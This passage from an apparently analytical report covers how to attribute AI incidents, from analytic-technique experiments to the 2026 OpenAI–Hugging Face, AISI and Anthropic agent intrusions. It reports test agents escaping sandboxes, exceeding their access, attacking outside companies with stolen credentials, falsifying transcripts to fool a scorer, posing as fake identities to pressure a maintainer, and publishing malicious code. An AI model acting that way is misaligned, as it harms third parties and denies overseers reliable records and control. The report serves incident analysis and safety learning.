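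The same researchers tested 62 Dutch military analysts and officer cadets. Without help, 66 per cent weighed the evidence on both sides, while only 19 per cent relied on supporting evidence alone. The bias that ACH is meant to correct may therefore be less common among analysts than its supporters assume.

### Making probabilities add up, then averaging them

Mandel and colleagues also tested whether adjusting the 50 analysts' answers afterwards would make them more accurate. They first replaced each analyst's four probabilities with the closest set that added up to 100 per cent. For example, 20, 30, 40 and 30 add up to 120, so each figure falls by five. This cut the average error from 23 points to 15 and almost eliminated the difference between the two groups. Dividing each figure by the total instead, which needs only a calculator, cut the error to 13 points.

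The researchers then averaged the corrected figures. With all 50 analysts, the error fell to 9 points, 61 per cent below its starting level. Most of the gain came from the first three analysts, so a small team can get much of the benefit. Giving more weight to analysts whose original figures were more coherent did not improve on a simple average.

Some of this improvement would occur even if the analysts knew nothing, because averaging cancels out extreme answers. Giving every tribe 25 per cent would have been off by only 13.5 points, which is better than the typical analyst, and averaging enough random answers gives nearly the same result. But the average of the 50 analysts had a smaller error than that, and it also ranked the tribes more accurately as the researchers added more people. Averaging random answers did not improve the ranking, so the analysts' answers must have contained some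 real knowledge that was hard to see in any one of them.

An invented example shows how an incident team could do this. Three analysts study the same evidence and write down their estimates without consulting one another:

| | Fault | Human attacker | Autonomous AI | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First analyst | 30% | 45% | 75% | 150% |
| Second analyst | 15% | 50% | 35% | 100% |
| Third analyst | 30% | 30% | 60% | 120% |
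| First analyst, corrected | 20% | 30% | 50% | 100% |
| Second analyst, corrected | 15% | 50% | 35% | 100% |
| Third analyst, corrected | 25% | 25% | 50% | 100% |
| **Average of the corrected figures** | **20%** | **35%** | **45%** | **100%** |

The first analyst's 75 per cent for autonomous AI falls to 50 when that analyst's figures are adjusted to add up to 100, and the team's average is 45. An official who had spoken only to the first analyst would have thought autonomous AI much more likely than the team does. The team should adjust each analyst's figures before averaging them, or the analysts with the largest totals will have the most influence. It should also report the spread, from 35 to 50 per cent for autonomous AI, and ask the second analyst why a human attacker seems more likely.

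Averaging analysts' estimates can't remove a mistake they all share. If all three analysts assume that agents cause 10 per cent of such incidents when the true share is 1 per cent, the average will be too high. Averaging is also a poor substitute for sharing evidence. If only one analyst has seen the agent's prompts, the others should read them before the team averages its estimates.

Mandel and colleagues cite a larger example from practice, in which Stastny and Lehner (2018) compared conventional intelligence forecasts with those from a classified prediction market, where analysts could see the group's combined estimate and revise their own. They found that the market's forecasts were substantially more accurate, though Mandel later argued in a commentary that it was too soon to tell whether this was so.

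Training in probability can help too. In an experiment by Mandel (2015), only 53 per cent of analysts consistently chose the hypothesis they had rated as more probable. After a short lesson in Bayesian reasoning, 83 per cent did.

### What ACH's defenders can reply

Supporters of ACH can fairly object that half a day is not long enough to learn it. Only five of the 25 trained analysts followed ACH's central rule, which is to count only the inconsistent evidence, while 19 added up the evidence on both sides. The experiment therefore tested ACH as new analysts use it, and nobody knows how they would have done after a year of practice. But longer training may not get analysts to follow the rule. Dhami and colleagues cite a study in which army intelligence officers resisted using ACH even after training and repeated instructions. In another experiment, only about a third of the law students trained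 in ACH said they had used the matrix.

Following the rule probably wouldn't have helped much with the tribes either. Suppose an analyst marks a clue as inconsistent when fewer than half of a tribe would match the man. The Acanda, Bango and Conda then have five inconsistencies each, and the Dengo, who are actually the second most likely, rank last with seven. Counting the strongest inconsistencies double leaves the same three tribes tied. The Conda rank first only if the analyst also removes the two clues that count against every tribe. ACH allows both adjustments, but an analyst could reasonably make one without the other.

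The data only partly rebut the complaint that the tasks were artificial. ACH did no better in the graffiti cases, which used words and doubtful informants, and experienced analysts gained nothing from using it on 60 untidy pieces of evidence about the USS Iowa. Mandel and colleagues argue that a method that fails on an easy problem is unlikely to succeed on a harder one. Their argument is not entirely convincing, because a matrix might be more useful when there is too much evidence to remember.

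More importantly, these experiments gave participants the list of hypotheses, so they could not test ACH's first step, which is to think of explanations that nobody has suggested yet. Dhami and colleagues describe one small study, of 27 junior engineers, that counted the hypotheses people came up with. ACH users did not consistently produce more than people using two other techniques, but the study had no group that worked without any technique. The tribe problem also did not test whether ACH can uncover deliberate deception, one of Heuer's main reasons for developing it, because the captured man in the problem had taken a truth serum.

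Most participants worked alone, whereas real analysts often work in teams. Convertino and colleagues (2008) had nine groups of three students use a shared version of ACH. All the groups showed confirmation bias, but it was stronger in those whose members started with similar beliefs. Since every group used ACH, the study can't show whether teams would do better without it. It does suggest that an incident team should include someone who doubts the leading explanation.

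The strongest argument for ACH may be that it leaves a record that others can check. In the tribe experiment, nine of the 25 ACH users reached final conclusions that did not match their own matrices, and only one scored the evidence consistently. Dhami and colleagues see this as a failure, since structured methods ought to make people more consistent. But a supervisor could have spotted those mismatches because the matrices were on paper. None of these experiments gave the matrices to a reviewer to test whether they would catch the errors, so this benefit is plausible but unproven.

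### ACH and language models

Researchers have also begun to give structured techniques to language models. *Before the Action* (2026) tests 15 models on 988 cases. Each model first answers directly, then works as an agent that can choose from 12 techniques, including ACH. Another model judges which answers are better. This design can show whether the judge prefers hypotheses produced with access to the techniques, but not whether ACH in particular leads to the correct explanation.

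*GroundWork* (2026) presents a program in which analysts and a language model map the arguments for competing judgments. Its developers evaluated it with worked scenarios and expert feedback, neither of which measures accuracy.

The way people put the question to a model may also bias its analysis. *Intelligence Without Integrity* (2026) tested 14 leading models and found that those most likely to reach correct conclusions under neutral conditions were often the most easily swayed by pressure towards a particular answer. It did not test ACH, but an engineer who asks a model to "fill in the matrix showing that our agent did this" may get a matrix slanted towards that conclusion.

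### How far the results apply to AI incidents

None of these experiments involved an AI incident, so applying their results to one means extrapolating. The results on coherence should carry over best, because the probabilities of mutually exclusive causes must add up to 100 per cent whatever the subject. There is also good reason to expect averaging to help, since Mandel and colleagues cite earlier studies in which averaging the estimates of two to five people gave most of the benefit. The size of the improvement is much less certain, because the 61 per cent reduction in error comes from a single problem with one set of correct answers.

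ACH might do better in an AI incident than it did in the laboratory, because the engineers would not be given a list of hypotheses and ACH would make them write one. It might also do worse, because many log entries depend on one another and the possible causes have very different base rates. Combining the matrix with Bayes' theorem would account for the base rates but not, by itself, for the dependence between log entries.

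A direct test would not be difficult to run. Researchers could give engineers the evidence that Alibaba or Cloudflare had in the first hour, with the names removed, and ask half of them to use ACH. Both companies later established the cause, so the researchers could measure accuracy without using a fictional scenario.

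## Judgment under time pressure, and fast analysis with AI tools

Incident responders will rarely have time to complete a full ACH matrix before an official has to decide whether to order a halt. Experiments show that people in a hurry consider fewer explanations and often give too much probability to the one they favour. AI tools can now process logs that would take people days to read in a matter of hours, which eases the time pressure but introduces other errors.

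### Fewer rivals, higher probabilities

In *Probability judgment and subadditivity*, Dougherty and Hunter (2003) asked people to judge probabilities in a task about populations. The probabilities people give in such tasks often add up to more than 100 per cent, and the totals were even higher under a time limit. They argue that people compare a hypothesis with the alternatives they can recall, and that a time limit cuts this recall short.

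Sprenger, Dougherty and colleagues (2011), in *Implications of Cognitive Load for Hypothesis Generation and Probability Judgment*, express the comparison as a formula, which they take from earlier work by Tversky and Koehler:

> judged probability = strength of the hypothesis ÷ (its strength + strength of the rivals considered)

Suppose the evidence for autonomous AI has a strength of 4, the evidence for a human attacker also 4, and the evidence for a fault 2. A responder who compares each cause with both rivals gets 40, 40 and 20 per cent. A hurried responder who compares each cause only with its strongest rival gets 50, 50 and 33 per cent, which add up to 133. Dividing each figure by that total gives about 38, 38 and 25 per cent, which is close to the right answer.

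But a responder who never thinks of a human attacker gets 67 per cent for autonomous AI and 33 for a fault. Those figures already add up to 100, so the correction does not reveal the omission. Sprenger and colleagues report that people tend to recall the more probable alternatives, so responders will usually forget the cause that seems rare. That is probably autonomous AI at a power company, but it could be a human attacker at an AI laboratory that has just spent weeks chasing its own agents.

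Distraction has a similar effect. In two of Sprenger and colleagues' experiments, people gave probabilities that added up to a larger total when their attention was divided. An engineer who estimates the cause of an outage while answering calls about it is distracted in much the same way.

Listing many rival explanations can cause a different mistake. In six experiments, Windschitl and Chambers, in *The Dud-Alternative Effect in Likelihood Judgment*, found that adding implausible alternatives often made people think the favoured answer was more likely, especially under time pressure. The effect appeared when people bet or described the likelihood without numbers, but not when they gave numerical estimates. Windschitl and Krizan (2005), in *Contingent Approaches to Making Likelihood Judgments about Polychotomous Cases*, used imaginary raffles and found that time pressure and non-numeric scales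 both made people more likely to compare their number of tickets with another player's instead of with the total.

The same could happen to a team that puts autonomous AI at 40 per cent and criminals, spies, insiders and a fault at 15 per cent each. Autonomous AI looks far more likely than any other single explanation, but that explanation is still more likely to be wrong than right. Responders should therefore write down percentages first and choose a term such as "likely" afterwards.

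Time pressure does not always make judgments worse. *Time-pressure effects on performance in a base-rate task* (2004) made four comparisons in which people learned from experience how often each of two outcomes occurred. Time pressure improved predictions in one comparison, because people chose the more common outcome more often. It worsened them in another and made no difference in the other two. A hurried engineer at a phone company who guesses "fault" will usually be right, but mainly because most incidents there are faults, and not because of evidence from the particular incident.

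### Hurried doctors and intelligence analysts

Medical diagnosis resembles attribution because doctors also have to choose among causes using incomplete evidence. In *The Influence of Time Pressure and Case Complexity on Physicians' Diagnostic performance*, Alqahtani asked hospital doctors in specialist training to diagnose eight written cases. After each case, a computer showed half of them a message that they were behind schedule, however fast they were working. *Does time pressure have a negative effect on diagnostic accuracy?* (Alqahtani, Rotgans and Mamede, 2016) and *Factors underlying suboptimal diagnostic performance* (Alqahtani, Rotgans and colleagues, 2018) each report a later experiment with much the same design. A correct diagnosis scored 1 and a partly correct one 0.5.

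| Experiment | Doctors | Seconds per case, hurried / unhurried | Average score, hurried / unhurried |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 37 | 144 / 156 | 0.53 / 0.54 |
| 2016 | 42 | 96 / 152 | 0.33 / 0.51 |
| 2018 | 75 | 86 / 182 | 0.44 / 0.53 |

We can learn little about haste from the first experiment, because the doctors hardly sped up. In the other two, they worked faster and their scores fell. But Norman and colleagues, whose experiment Alqahtani discusses, found no loss of accuracy among doctors who spent about 30 per cent less time on 20 cases. Alqahtani suggests that those cases were so hard that extra time would not have helped. The 2016 data fit this explanation only loosely. On the four hardest cases, the difference between the groups just missed statistical significance, which is weak evidence that there was no difference. The more experienced half of the doctors also showed no clear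 effect, but that comparison involved only about 20 people.

In the 2018 experiment, the doctors also listed the other diagnoses they had thought of. Hurried doctors named 0.37 plausible alternatives per case, compared with 0.51 for the others, and reported more stress. These results are consistent with Dougherty and Hunter's explanation, but they do not prove that thinking of fewer alternatives caused the errors, because the doctors listed alternatives only after diagnosing and the statistical model did not include accuracy.

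Attribution is a worry when the responder has some relevant experience but not enough to recognise the cause on sight, as is the case for most engineers facing a misbehaving agent.

In the closest study of intelligence analysts, *Aiding the Intelligence Analyst in Situations of Data Overload*, Patterson, Roth and Woods (1999) asked ten professional analysts why the Ariane 501 rocket had failed on its maiden flight. The analysts, none of them rocket experts, had a tight deadline and about 2,000 reports. Every analyst missed some of the nine documents that the researchers had identified as especially good. Four analysts who relied on some of these documents took longer, read more and made fewer false statements than four who relied on none.

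The false statements came from normally correct assumptions that did not hold this time, errors in the documents, and information that later reports had overturned. The study had no group working without a deadline, so it can't show how much the deadline contributed to these errors. A hurried briefing should still be checked for all three problems. There seems to be no comparable experiment with security responders.

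Analysts can get the steps of an investigation out of order even without a deadline. *Development and Content Validation of the Analysis Support Guide* (Dhami and Careless, 2021) describes a test in which 144 UK analysts put six stages of an investigation in order. Only 16 per cent chose the logical order, and analysts tended to skip or postpone planning and to interpret results before processing the data. Training and experience made no difference.

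### Four techniques for the first hours

A *key assumptions check* takes about fifteen minutes. The team writes down up to five things it is taking for granted. For each one, it asks how the leading explanation would change if the assumption were false, and how quickly someone could find out. At Cloudflare, one assumption would have been "the status page failed for the same reason as the network". One engineer could have checked that while the others kept working. The technique is aimed at the first kind of error in the Ariane study.

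A *reduced matrix* keeps only the most diagnostic evidence. One workable rule is to drop any item that is less than three times as probable under one cause as under another. In the invented prescription company case, the team would keep the varied commands and the leaked credentials, and drop the day without a ransom demand, which was only 1.9 times as probable under autonomous AI as under a human attacker.

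With all three items, autonomous AI and a human attacker were level at 49 per cent. If the team drops the silence and keeps the same priors, a human attacker leads by 64 per cent to 34. Neither result is clearly better, because the silence meant little if the attacker was a spy. A team that drops an item should therefore say which explanation it favoured, especially if several dropped items favoured the same one.

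A *named dissenter* argues for the second most likely cause and looks for causes nobody has listed. Someone who doubts the leading explanation will probably do this better than someone told to pretend to. It also helps if the dissenter has not spent the past hour reading the alerts. The dissenter writes a few sentences, which go to the official unedited.

Indicator lists written before any incident have the best support from the experiments on haste, though it is indirect. If hurried people fail to recall possible explanations, a printed list can remind them. The list should group causes into a few broad categories, because adding far-fetched causes could make the favoured one look stronger. It should also include where each record is kept and whom to ring for it at night.

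| Finding | Points towards | Reason for caution |
|---|---|---|
| Alerts coincide with an agent's recorded actions | Autonomous AI, or a person directing the agent | The timestamps may be wrong |
| A prompt asks for the harmful action | Human attacker | Someone may have planted it |
| Activity continues after the team pauses its agents | Human attacker, or another organisation's agent | An agent may have left a script running |
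| Trouble starts after a software change and stops when the team undoes it | Fault | An agent may have made the change |

None of these four techniques appears to have been tested at the speed an incident demands. Dhami and Careless's guide contains similar prompts for each stage of an investigation. They asked 14 analysts to comment on its content, which doesn't show whether it improves judgments. They also point out that structured techniques in general lack an evidence base. The case for using the short versions is that they take little time and address errors found in experiments.

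### How AI tools change the clock

The July intrusion left Hugging Face with a log of more than 17,000 events. The company's own AI agents reconstructed the timeline, listed the passwords and keys the intruder had touched, and separated real damage from decoys. Hugging Face says this took hours instead of the usual days, but it gives no error rate for the analysis.

The company lost some time at the start because it first tried commercial models, whose safety filters blocked its requests for containing real attack commands. It then ran GLM-5.2, a model with publicly available weights, on its own servers, which also kept the stolen credentials within the company. An organisation that wants AI help in the first hours of an incident needs to choose such a model in advance, install it and test it on old logs.

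Fast analysis did not settle the attribution. Hugging Face still did not know which model had powered the intruder's agents when it published its account. AI tools speed up work on the records a team already holds, but they do not speed up a response from another company that holds the agent's prompts.

### Errors in AI-assisted analysis

The best account of what can go wrong is *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). OpenAI invited two staff members of METR and one of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, to investigate at its offices for six days. They had about 1,300 transcripts of agents' actions and reasoning, many of them millions of words long. They gave most of the reading to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, using credits worth roughly $400,000. They write that an investigation like this would have been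 completely infeasible in the time without AI.

They also say these agents are often unreliable. One left a large amount of data out of a draft chart, and the investigators did not notice for some time. Another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. The agents wrote well over a thousand pages of analysis that was often hard to follow, so the humans could check only part of it. They think a reasonable human researcher with enough time would have avoided most of these errors.

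The bias they describe matters more for attribution than the slips. GPT-5.6 Sol often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading. In one transcript, an agent used stolen credentials to submit malicious code to Hugging Face under a harmless description, and the analysis agent did not make clear that this was deceptive. A second analysis agent, asked to review the case, replied that the first might have overstated the concern, since other agents had approved the submission and the owner might have too. Whether anyone with authority approved an action separates autonomous AI from a person directing an agent, and on that question the tool favoured the innocent explanation.

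GPT-5.6 Sol was also a suspect, since about 5 per cent of the agents in the intrusion ran on it. The investigators noticed no specific lie from the model but could not rule out that it had misled them. They also worried that reading the transcripts might encourage it to side with other agents.

The investigators' conclusions kept changing as they received more data. After their second visit, they and OpenAI worked out that the transcripts they had been given covered only about 30 per cent of the relevant activity. On the third visit, they saw a fuller set and found that some agents had falsified their own records, so that transcripts showed output from commands that had never run. At least 96 transcripts contained such tampering, which an earlier AI search for deception had missed.

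### Checking the tools

The model that does the analysis should come from a different developer than the model under suspicion. If that isn't possible, a second model can repeat part of the work. Two models may miss the same things, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between a model and a person reading the raw log. Logs can also contain text written by an attacker, including instructions to the model reading them, so the analysis agents should be able to read files and do nothing else.

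People should read the log entries behind every finding that could change the attribution. It helps to ask the tool for ten findings with the exact entries attached rather than a long report. Timestamps need particular care. Wijk and colleagues had to estimate the times of most agent actions, and tested their method on about 139,000 actions with known times. The estimates were within five minutes in 99.8 per cent of cases, but the worst was off by about nine hours. An error of that size could have hidden the match that led Alibaba to its agent.

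To check for gaps, Wijk and colleagues picked 100 of the agents' messages at random, searched their transcripts for the sender of each, and found all but one. An incident team could do a smaller check by hand, looking for 60 random log entries in the AI-written timeline. If none is missing, the true share of missing entries is probably below 5 per cent (3 ÷ 60), which could still mean 850 missing entries in a log of 17,000 events.

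Reports that an AI tool found nothing deserve the most suspicion. Suppose a team has all of an agent's prompts and thinks it equally likely that a person directed the agent or that it acted alone. The tool searches the prompts and finds no instruction to do harm. If it catches 95 per cent of such instructions, the chance that a person directed the agent falls from 50 per cent to 5 per cent. If it catches only 60 per cent, the chance falls to 29 per cent. The team can estimate the tool's detection rate by hiding 20 invented instructions in a copy of the prompts and counting how many it finds.

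### Hour one, hour six and day one

The timetable below is an untested proposal. It assumes that the team has prepared its indicator lists and analysis model in advance.

| Time | What the team can produce | Usual confidence | What it can't yet produce |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hour one | List of causes; separate percentages from each responder, corrected and averaged; key assumptions; requests to preserve prompts and logs | Low | A finding that nobody directed an agent |
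| Hour six | Reduced matrix; AI-written timeline with the decisive entries checked by hand; dissenter's note | Low, or moderate if independent records agree | Reliable statements that something did not happen |
| Day one | Full matrix with base rates; comparison with logs the intruder could not reach; the hosting company's answers, if they have arrived | Low to moderate, or high if prompts and independent logs agree | A complete account of the incident |

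In the first hour, the team's probability estimates will come mostly from base rates. For a large power cut, the team might start at 95 per cent for a fault and change that figure only if it has already seen an indicator on its list. Asking for records to be preserved matters as much as the estimate, because AI agents and human attackers can both delete logs, and some systems overwrite them within hours.

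Investigators may be able to find or rule out a simple fault before hour six. Cloudflare's engineers found theirs well within that time, and undoing a change is a quick test. If the incident continues after every attempt to undo recent changes, that is evidence against the fault hypothesis, though not against a hardware failure.

Pausing the organisation's own agents is another quick test, and a much smaller step than a general halt. If the harmful activity stops at once, the team should suspect those agents more. If it continues, the agents may still be responsible, because a script they started can keep running after they stop. Wijk and colleagues traced one message to such a script, which posted it about three and a half hours after the agent's transcript ended. The team should therefore look for leftover scripts before it tells an official that the agents have been ruled out.

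## How the AI agent intrusions of 2026 were attributed

Hugging Face cut off the intruder on 13 July, but nobody connected the intrusion with OpenAI until a week later. OpenAI had records of its agents' actions but did not know that the agents had reached Hugging Face, while Hugging Face had thousands of log entries from the intrusion without knowing whose agents had made them.

### What each company knew, and when

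OpenAI had signs of trouble well before July. It reports that around 26 May, an internal team saw an agent using a package server as a message board and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert about something scanning the research network. Responders traced the scanning to ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit flaws in software. They found the agents were passing messages through the package server and using it to reach other parts of the network. The staff on call advised that there was no need to stop the test.

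The responders correctly traced the activity to AI agents but left the agents running. The alert may have seemed less serious than it was because scanning a network is unsurprising for an agent in a hacking test.

The server failed late on 4 July. The next day, responders found signs of a takeover, including an unauthorised user account. They took the server offline, preserved its storage and revoked the agents' credentials. By 6 July they had blocked the weaknesses they knew about, but the leaders responsible for incident response did not yet know about the message board or how much it mattered. Security tests resumed on 7 July.

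Agents reached the public internet again on 8 July and Hugging Face's production systems on 11 July. Wijk and colleagues estimate that roughly 1,200 agents used a new message board and that about 700 of them joined the attack.

Hugging Face published its notice on 16 July. Its investigators had correctly worked out that an autonomous agent system had carried out the intrusion, but they assumed that someone was using it. Hugging Face referred to an "attacker" and reported the incident to law enforcement. It suggested that the unknown model could be either a hosted model that the attacker had jailbroken (tricked into ignoring its safety rules) or an open-weight model without restrictions. Both possibilities implied that a person had chosen the model for the attack.

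When OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, it saw itself as a possible victim, a customer that wanted to know whether the intrusion had affected its own data. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) lists this inquiry under 16 July, based on a conference talk by OpenAI.

At 12:03 UTC on 19 July, a monitoring tool flagged unusual activity by accounts connected with the package server. Responders linked the activity to ExploitGym and began stopping the test runs at 17:37. The alert concerned attacks on OpenAI's own infrastructure, which were separate from the intrusion into Hugging Face, so nothing yet connected the alert to that intrusion.

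The connection came from an account on an outside storage service where the agents had kept material for later attacks. On 20 July, responders found Hugging Face credentials among the account's files and asked the company to replace them. Hugging Face answered that it had already replaced two of them in response to the intrusion. It had also found the same storage account and the hostname (network name) of OpenAI's package server.

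OpenAI announced its models' involvement on 21 July, but stopping the models took longer. By 23 July, staff had reported that every workload using the main experimental model's family was shut down, but on 29 July OpenAI found and stopped one more version. When an official orders a halt, the first report of full compliance may be wrong.

### Replaying the evidence as a matrix

The table lists the main evidence the companies had by each date. The 5 July rows cover the takeover of OpenAI's package server, and the rest the intrusion into Hugging Face.

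| Date | Evidence | Fault | Human attacker | Autonomous AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 July | Server failed under heavy traffic from agents | Consistent | Consistent | Consistent |
| 5 July | Unauthorised account and administrator-level changes | Inconsistent | Consistent | Consistent |
| 5 July | Test agents had scanned the network and passed messages through the server (found on 27 June) | Inconsistent | Inconsistent | Consistent |
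| 16 July | Thousands of actions from short-lived sandboxes | Inconsistent | Consistent | Consistent |
| 16 July | Use of stolen credentials | Inconsistent | Consistent | Consistent |
| 16 July | Software resembling a security-research tool | Inconsistent | Consistent | Consistent |
| 20 July | Same credentials and storage account in both investigations | Inconsistent | Consistent | Consistent |
| 20 July | OpenAI's hostname in Hugging Face's investigation | Inconsistent | Consistent | Consistent |
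| 20 July | OpenAI had set the agents a test, not an attack on Hugging Face | Consistent | Inconsistent | Consistent |

On 5 July, the unauthorised account was strong evidence against an ordinary fault, but a human intruder or an agent could have created it equally easily. The finding from 27 June that agents were already misusing the same server was more useful for distinguishing between the two. It was only weak evidence against a human attacker, who could have used the agents' traffic as cover, but without it the evidence would not have favoured either a human attacker or autonomous AI.

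As of 16 July, all of Hugging Face's evidence counted against a fault, but none of it distinguished a person directing agents from agents acting on their own. Suppose the investigators had begun by thinking a human attacker 20 times as probable as autonomous AI. If each of the 17,000 events in their log was equally probable under both explanations, the ratio would still have been 20 to 1 after they had read them all. A large log can make an attribution look well supported when the evidence supports only part of it.

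The choice of data might have been a better clue than the resemblance to a security-research tool. In hindsight, that resemblance seems to point to a laboratory's test, but criminals can use research tools too. OpenAI reports that the agents downloaded private material belonging to a cybersecurity benchmark, a standard set of test problems. This material would be far more useful to an agent trying to pass such a test than to an extortionist, although a spy might want it too. But Hugging Face's notice mentioned only "a limited set of internal datasets".

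### The hypothesis that nobody listed

Hugging Face's notice did not mention the possibility that the agents belonged to an AI developer's own test and that nobody had told them to attack. The omission is understandable because people had directed the agents in the best-known earlier case, which Anthropic disclosed in November 2025. Hugging Face also wrote that its own intrusion matched the "agentic attacker" scenario that the industry had been forecasting, and such a forecast makes it easy to assume that an attacker is directing any agent involved.

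OpenAI had more reason to consider that its own agents might be responsible. They had reached the internet without permission in May and taken over a server by early July, and OpenAI's security tests had resumed before the intrusion began. If OpenAI had listed "one of our own agents" as a hypothesis on 17 July, it could have sent Hugging Face the package server's hostname and asked whether it appeared in the logs. That might have led to the discovery three days earlier, if Hugging Face had already come across the hostname.

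### What the match on 20 July proved

The strength of the match can be illustrated with invented numbers. Suppose investigators had put the chance that OpenAI's agents were behind the Hugging Face intrusion at 1 per cent, and that the shared credentials, storage account and hostname would all turn up in 90 per cent of cases if the agents were responsible, but in only 1 in 10,000 if the two incidents were unrelated. The match would then raise the chance to about 99 per cent. The three details are best treated as one piece of evidence, since OpenAI had found the credentials in the storage account.

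The match shows only that the attack involved OpenAI's systems, not that nobody was directing it. An outsider who had taken over the package server and used it to attack Hugging Face could have left behind the same hostname, credentials and account. To rule that out, OpenAI had to examine what it had asked the agents to do and what they had done. The match was so important because investigators learned from it whose records to examine.

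OpenAI's first announcement expressed both certainty and caution. *Hugging Face Publishes a Technical Writeup of the OpenAI Autonomous Exploit* quotes the company as writing "we now know" that its models had driven the incident. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* quotes the same announcement as calling its findings preliminary. Both descriptions were fair, because the evidence for which agents had done it was already strong, but evidence for why they had done it and how far they had got was still coming in.

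The account of the motive has since changed. In July, OpenAI wrote that the agents had gone to extreme lengths to get the test's solution. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents mainly wanted to find out how the automatic scorer worked. Many of the agents had impossible tasks and had already found a way to generate the answers, but they wrongly believed that the scorer would also check how they had obtained them.

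Hugging Face revised its account too. Its first notice described activity over a weekend. *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, by noze, describes a much fuller report of 27 July, which covers 9 to 13 July. An investigator who searched only the weekend's logs would have missed the start. According to Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, the company later corrected its wording to say that the whole campaign lasted about four and a half days and the activity inside its systems about two and a half.

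According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI contributed to the 27 July report. Its contribution probably made the report more complete, but also means later agreement between the two companies' accounts is not independent confirmation. The details they compared on 20 July are better evidence, because each company had found them separately.

### Why the case looks easier now

The 27 June alert looks decisive because we know what followed. We can't judge the decision to leave the test running without knowing how many similar alerts were not followed by a break-in. If a laboratory's tests set off 200 such alerts a year and only one is followed by a break-in, responders who dismiss every alert will be right 199 times. They may still be wrong to dismiss them, since pausing a test is a minor disruption compared with the harm a break-in can do.

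The matrix has the same problem, because someone who already knew the answer chose its nine pieces of evidence from months of records. A responder on 5 July had a broken server to restore and many other facts to consider, most of which turned out not to matter.

OpenAI accepts that it could have responded sooner to some of the early signals, and it has changed its procedure. When its monitoring of models' reasoning raises a severe alert, staff now have 30 minutes to establish conclusively that it is a false alarm. If they can't, the company expects them to pause the activity. They don't have to settle the cause before stopping a test, which suits an activity that can be interrupted with little harm. The rule would be much harder to apply to an AI system that a hospital relies on.

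OpenAI also estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That is encouraging, but the company improved its searches for this behaviour after seeing what the agents had done, so this is a weaker test than catching a new kind of misbehaviour.

### When agents alter their own transcripts

Wijk and colleagues found that agents had made small changes to their own transcripts in roughly 7 per cent of the transcripts they evaluated. These agents were trying to fool the automatic scorer. OpenAI reports that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors ultimately receive. The two statements are hard to reconcile unless they refer to different records. Wijk and colleagues had not seen OpenAI's report before publication, and checking its claims was outside the scope of their work.

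The 7 per cent figure may understate the problem, because an agent has most reason to alter the entries that show it breaking the rules, which are the ones an investigator most needs. OpenAI found little evidence that the agents were trying to deceive human reviewers, but a false entry written for a scorer can also mislead a person who reads it later.

Investigators can still use transcripts, but they should treat each one as the agent's own account and compare it with records the agent could not change. In this case, OpenAI had written the test's instructions and could check them without a transcript. The details that matched at OpenAI and Hugging Face were also hard to fake, because someone would have had to plant them at both companies. A claim that an agent stopped short of some action is much weaker if the only evidence is that agent's transcript.

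### A case in which the operator held the logs

The UK's AISI attributed its incident far more quickly. On the morning of 28 July, its security monitoring flagged data leaving a test system. AISI reports that the team running the test began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes and found that the agent had proposed a malicious change to a public open-source project. The institute stopped all the related tests within an hour of the alert. It also isolated the machines and disabled internal access to its most capable models.

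AISI knew which agents were running on the flagged system and could read what they had done. OpenAI had made its disclosure a week earlier, so it no longer seemed far-fetched that an agent had acted on its own. The institute then spent days reviewing all the runs with automated scans and human experts. It catalogued 19 unsanctioned actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

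Someone outside AISI could easily have blamed a human attacker. To the project's maintainer, who decides which changes to accept, a person with several fake accounts would have been the obvious explanation. The agent had invented several identities and used them to press the maintainer to approve the malicious code. When someone challenged the proposal in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless. The maintainer refused the change.

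The comparison with OpenAI needs some care, because OpenAI also traced its alerts of 27 June and 19 July to its own test, the second within about five and a half hours. OpenAI took much longer to connect its agents with an intrusion at another company. AISI did not have to make that connection because it began with its own outgoing traffic. AISI's hour is also counted from the alert, and the agents had been taking unsanctioned actions since 25 July.

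AISI has been more cautious about what the agents understood. It cannot yet say when they realised they were affecting real people, or how far they believed they were in a fictional exercise. It did not need to answer these questions to be confident about which system had acted and to stop it.

### How Anthropic changed its diagnosis

Anthropic began reviewing its old test runs on 23 July and stopped all its cybersecurity tests the same day. By the next day it had identified its first three incidents. It notified the affected organisations on 27 July and published an account on 30 July.

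In that first account, Anthropic mostly blamed the misconfiguration that had left the tests connected to the internet, because Claude appeared to believe the real systems were part of the exercise. The evidence for this belief was mainly the reasoning Claude wrote as it worked.

On 31 August, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* blamed both a failure of operational security and two alignment problems. In its full assessment in September, Anthropic withdrew the July explanation and wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs "based solely on what Claude said it believed". It now identified biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way justifies continuing, and recklessness, in which it keeps pursuing a task that could cause harm.

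In the most serious case, Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to the public repository from which most people install Python software, and fifteen real systems installed it. Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote that it was in a simulation. It could have been honestly mistaken, or it could have been finding reasons to continue, so Anthropic needed evidence that would distinguish between these explanations.

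In one test, separate copies of Mythos 5 saw the results of each action without the rest of the transcript. According to noze's *Anthropic corrects the diagnosis on its cyber incidents*, the copies judged that the results came from real systems 79 per cent of the time, whereas the model had recognised this in only 1 per cent of its actions during the incident itself.

Anthropic also restarted the model from various points in the transcript, after editing what it saw. If a false belief had been the main reason for the attack, correcting that belief should have stopped it. Mythos 5 stopped only when the evidence that the systems were real was unambiguous. Clearer signs short of that made it more willing to acknowledge possible harm but had no meaningful effect on what it did. Evidence from the model's internal activity also suggested that a false belief was not the main reason, but Anthropic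 considers that evidence weak.

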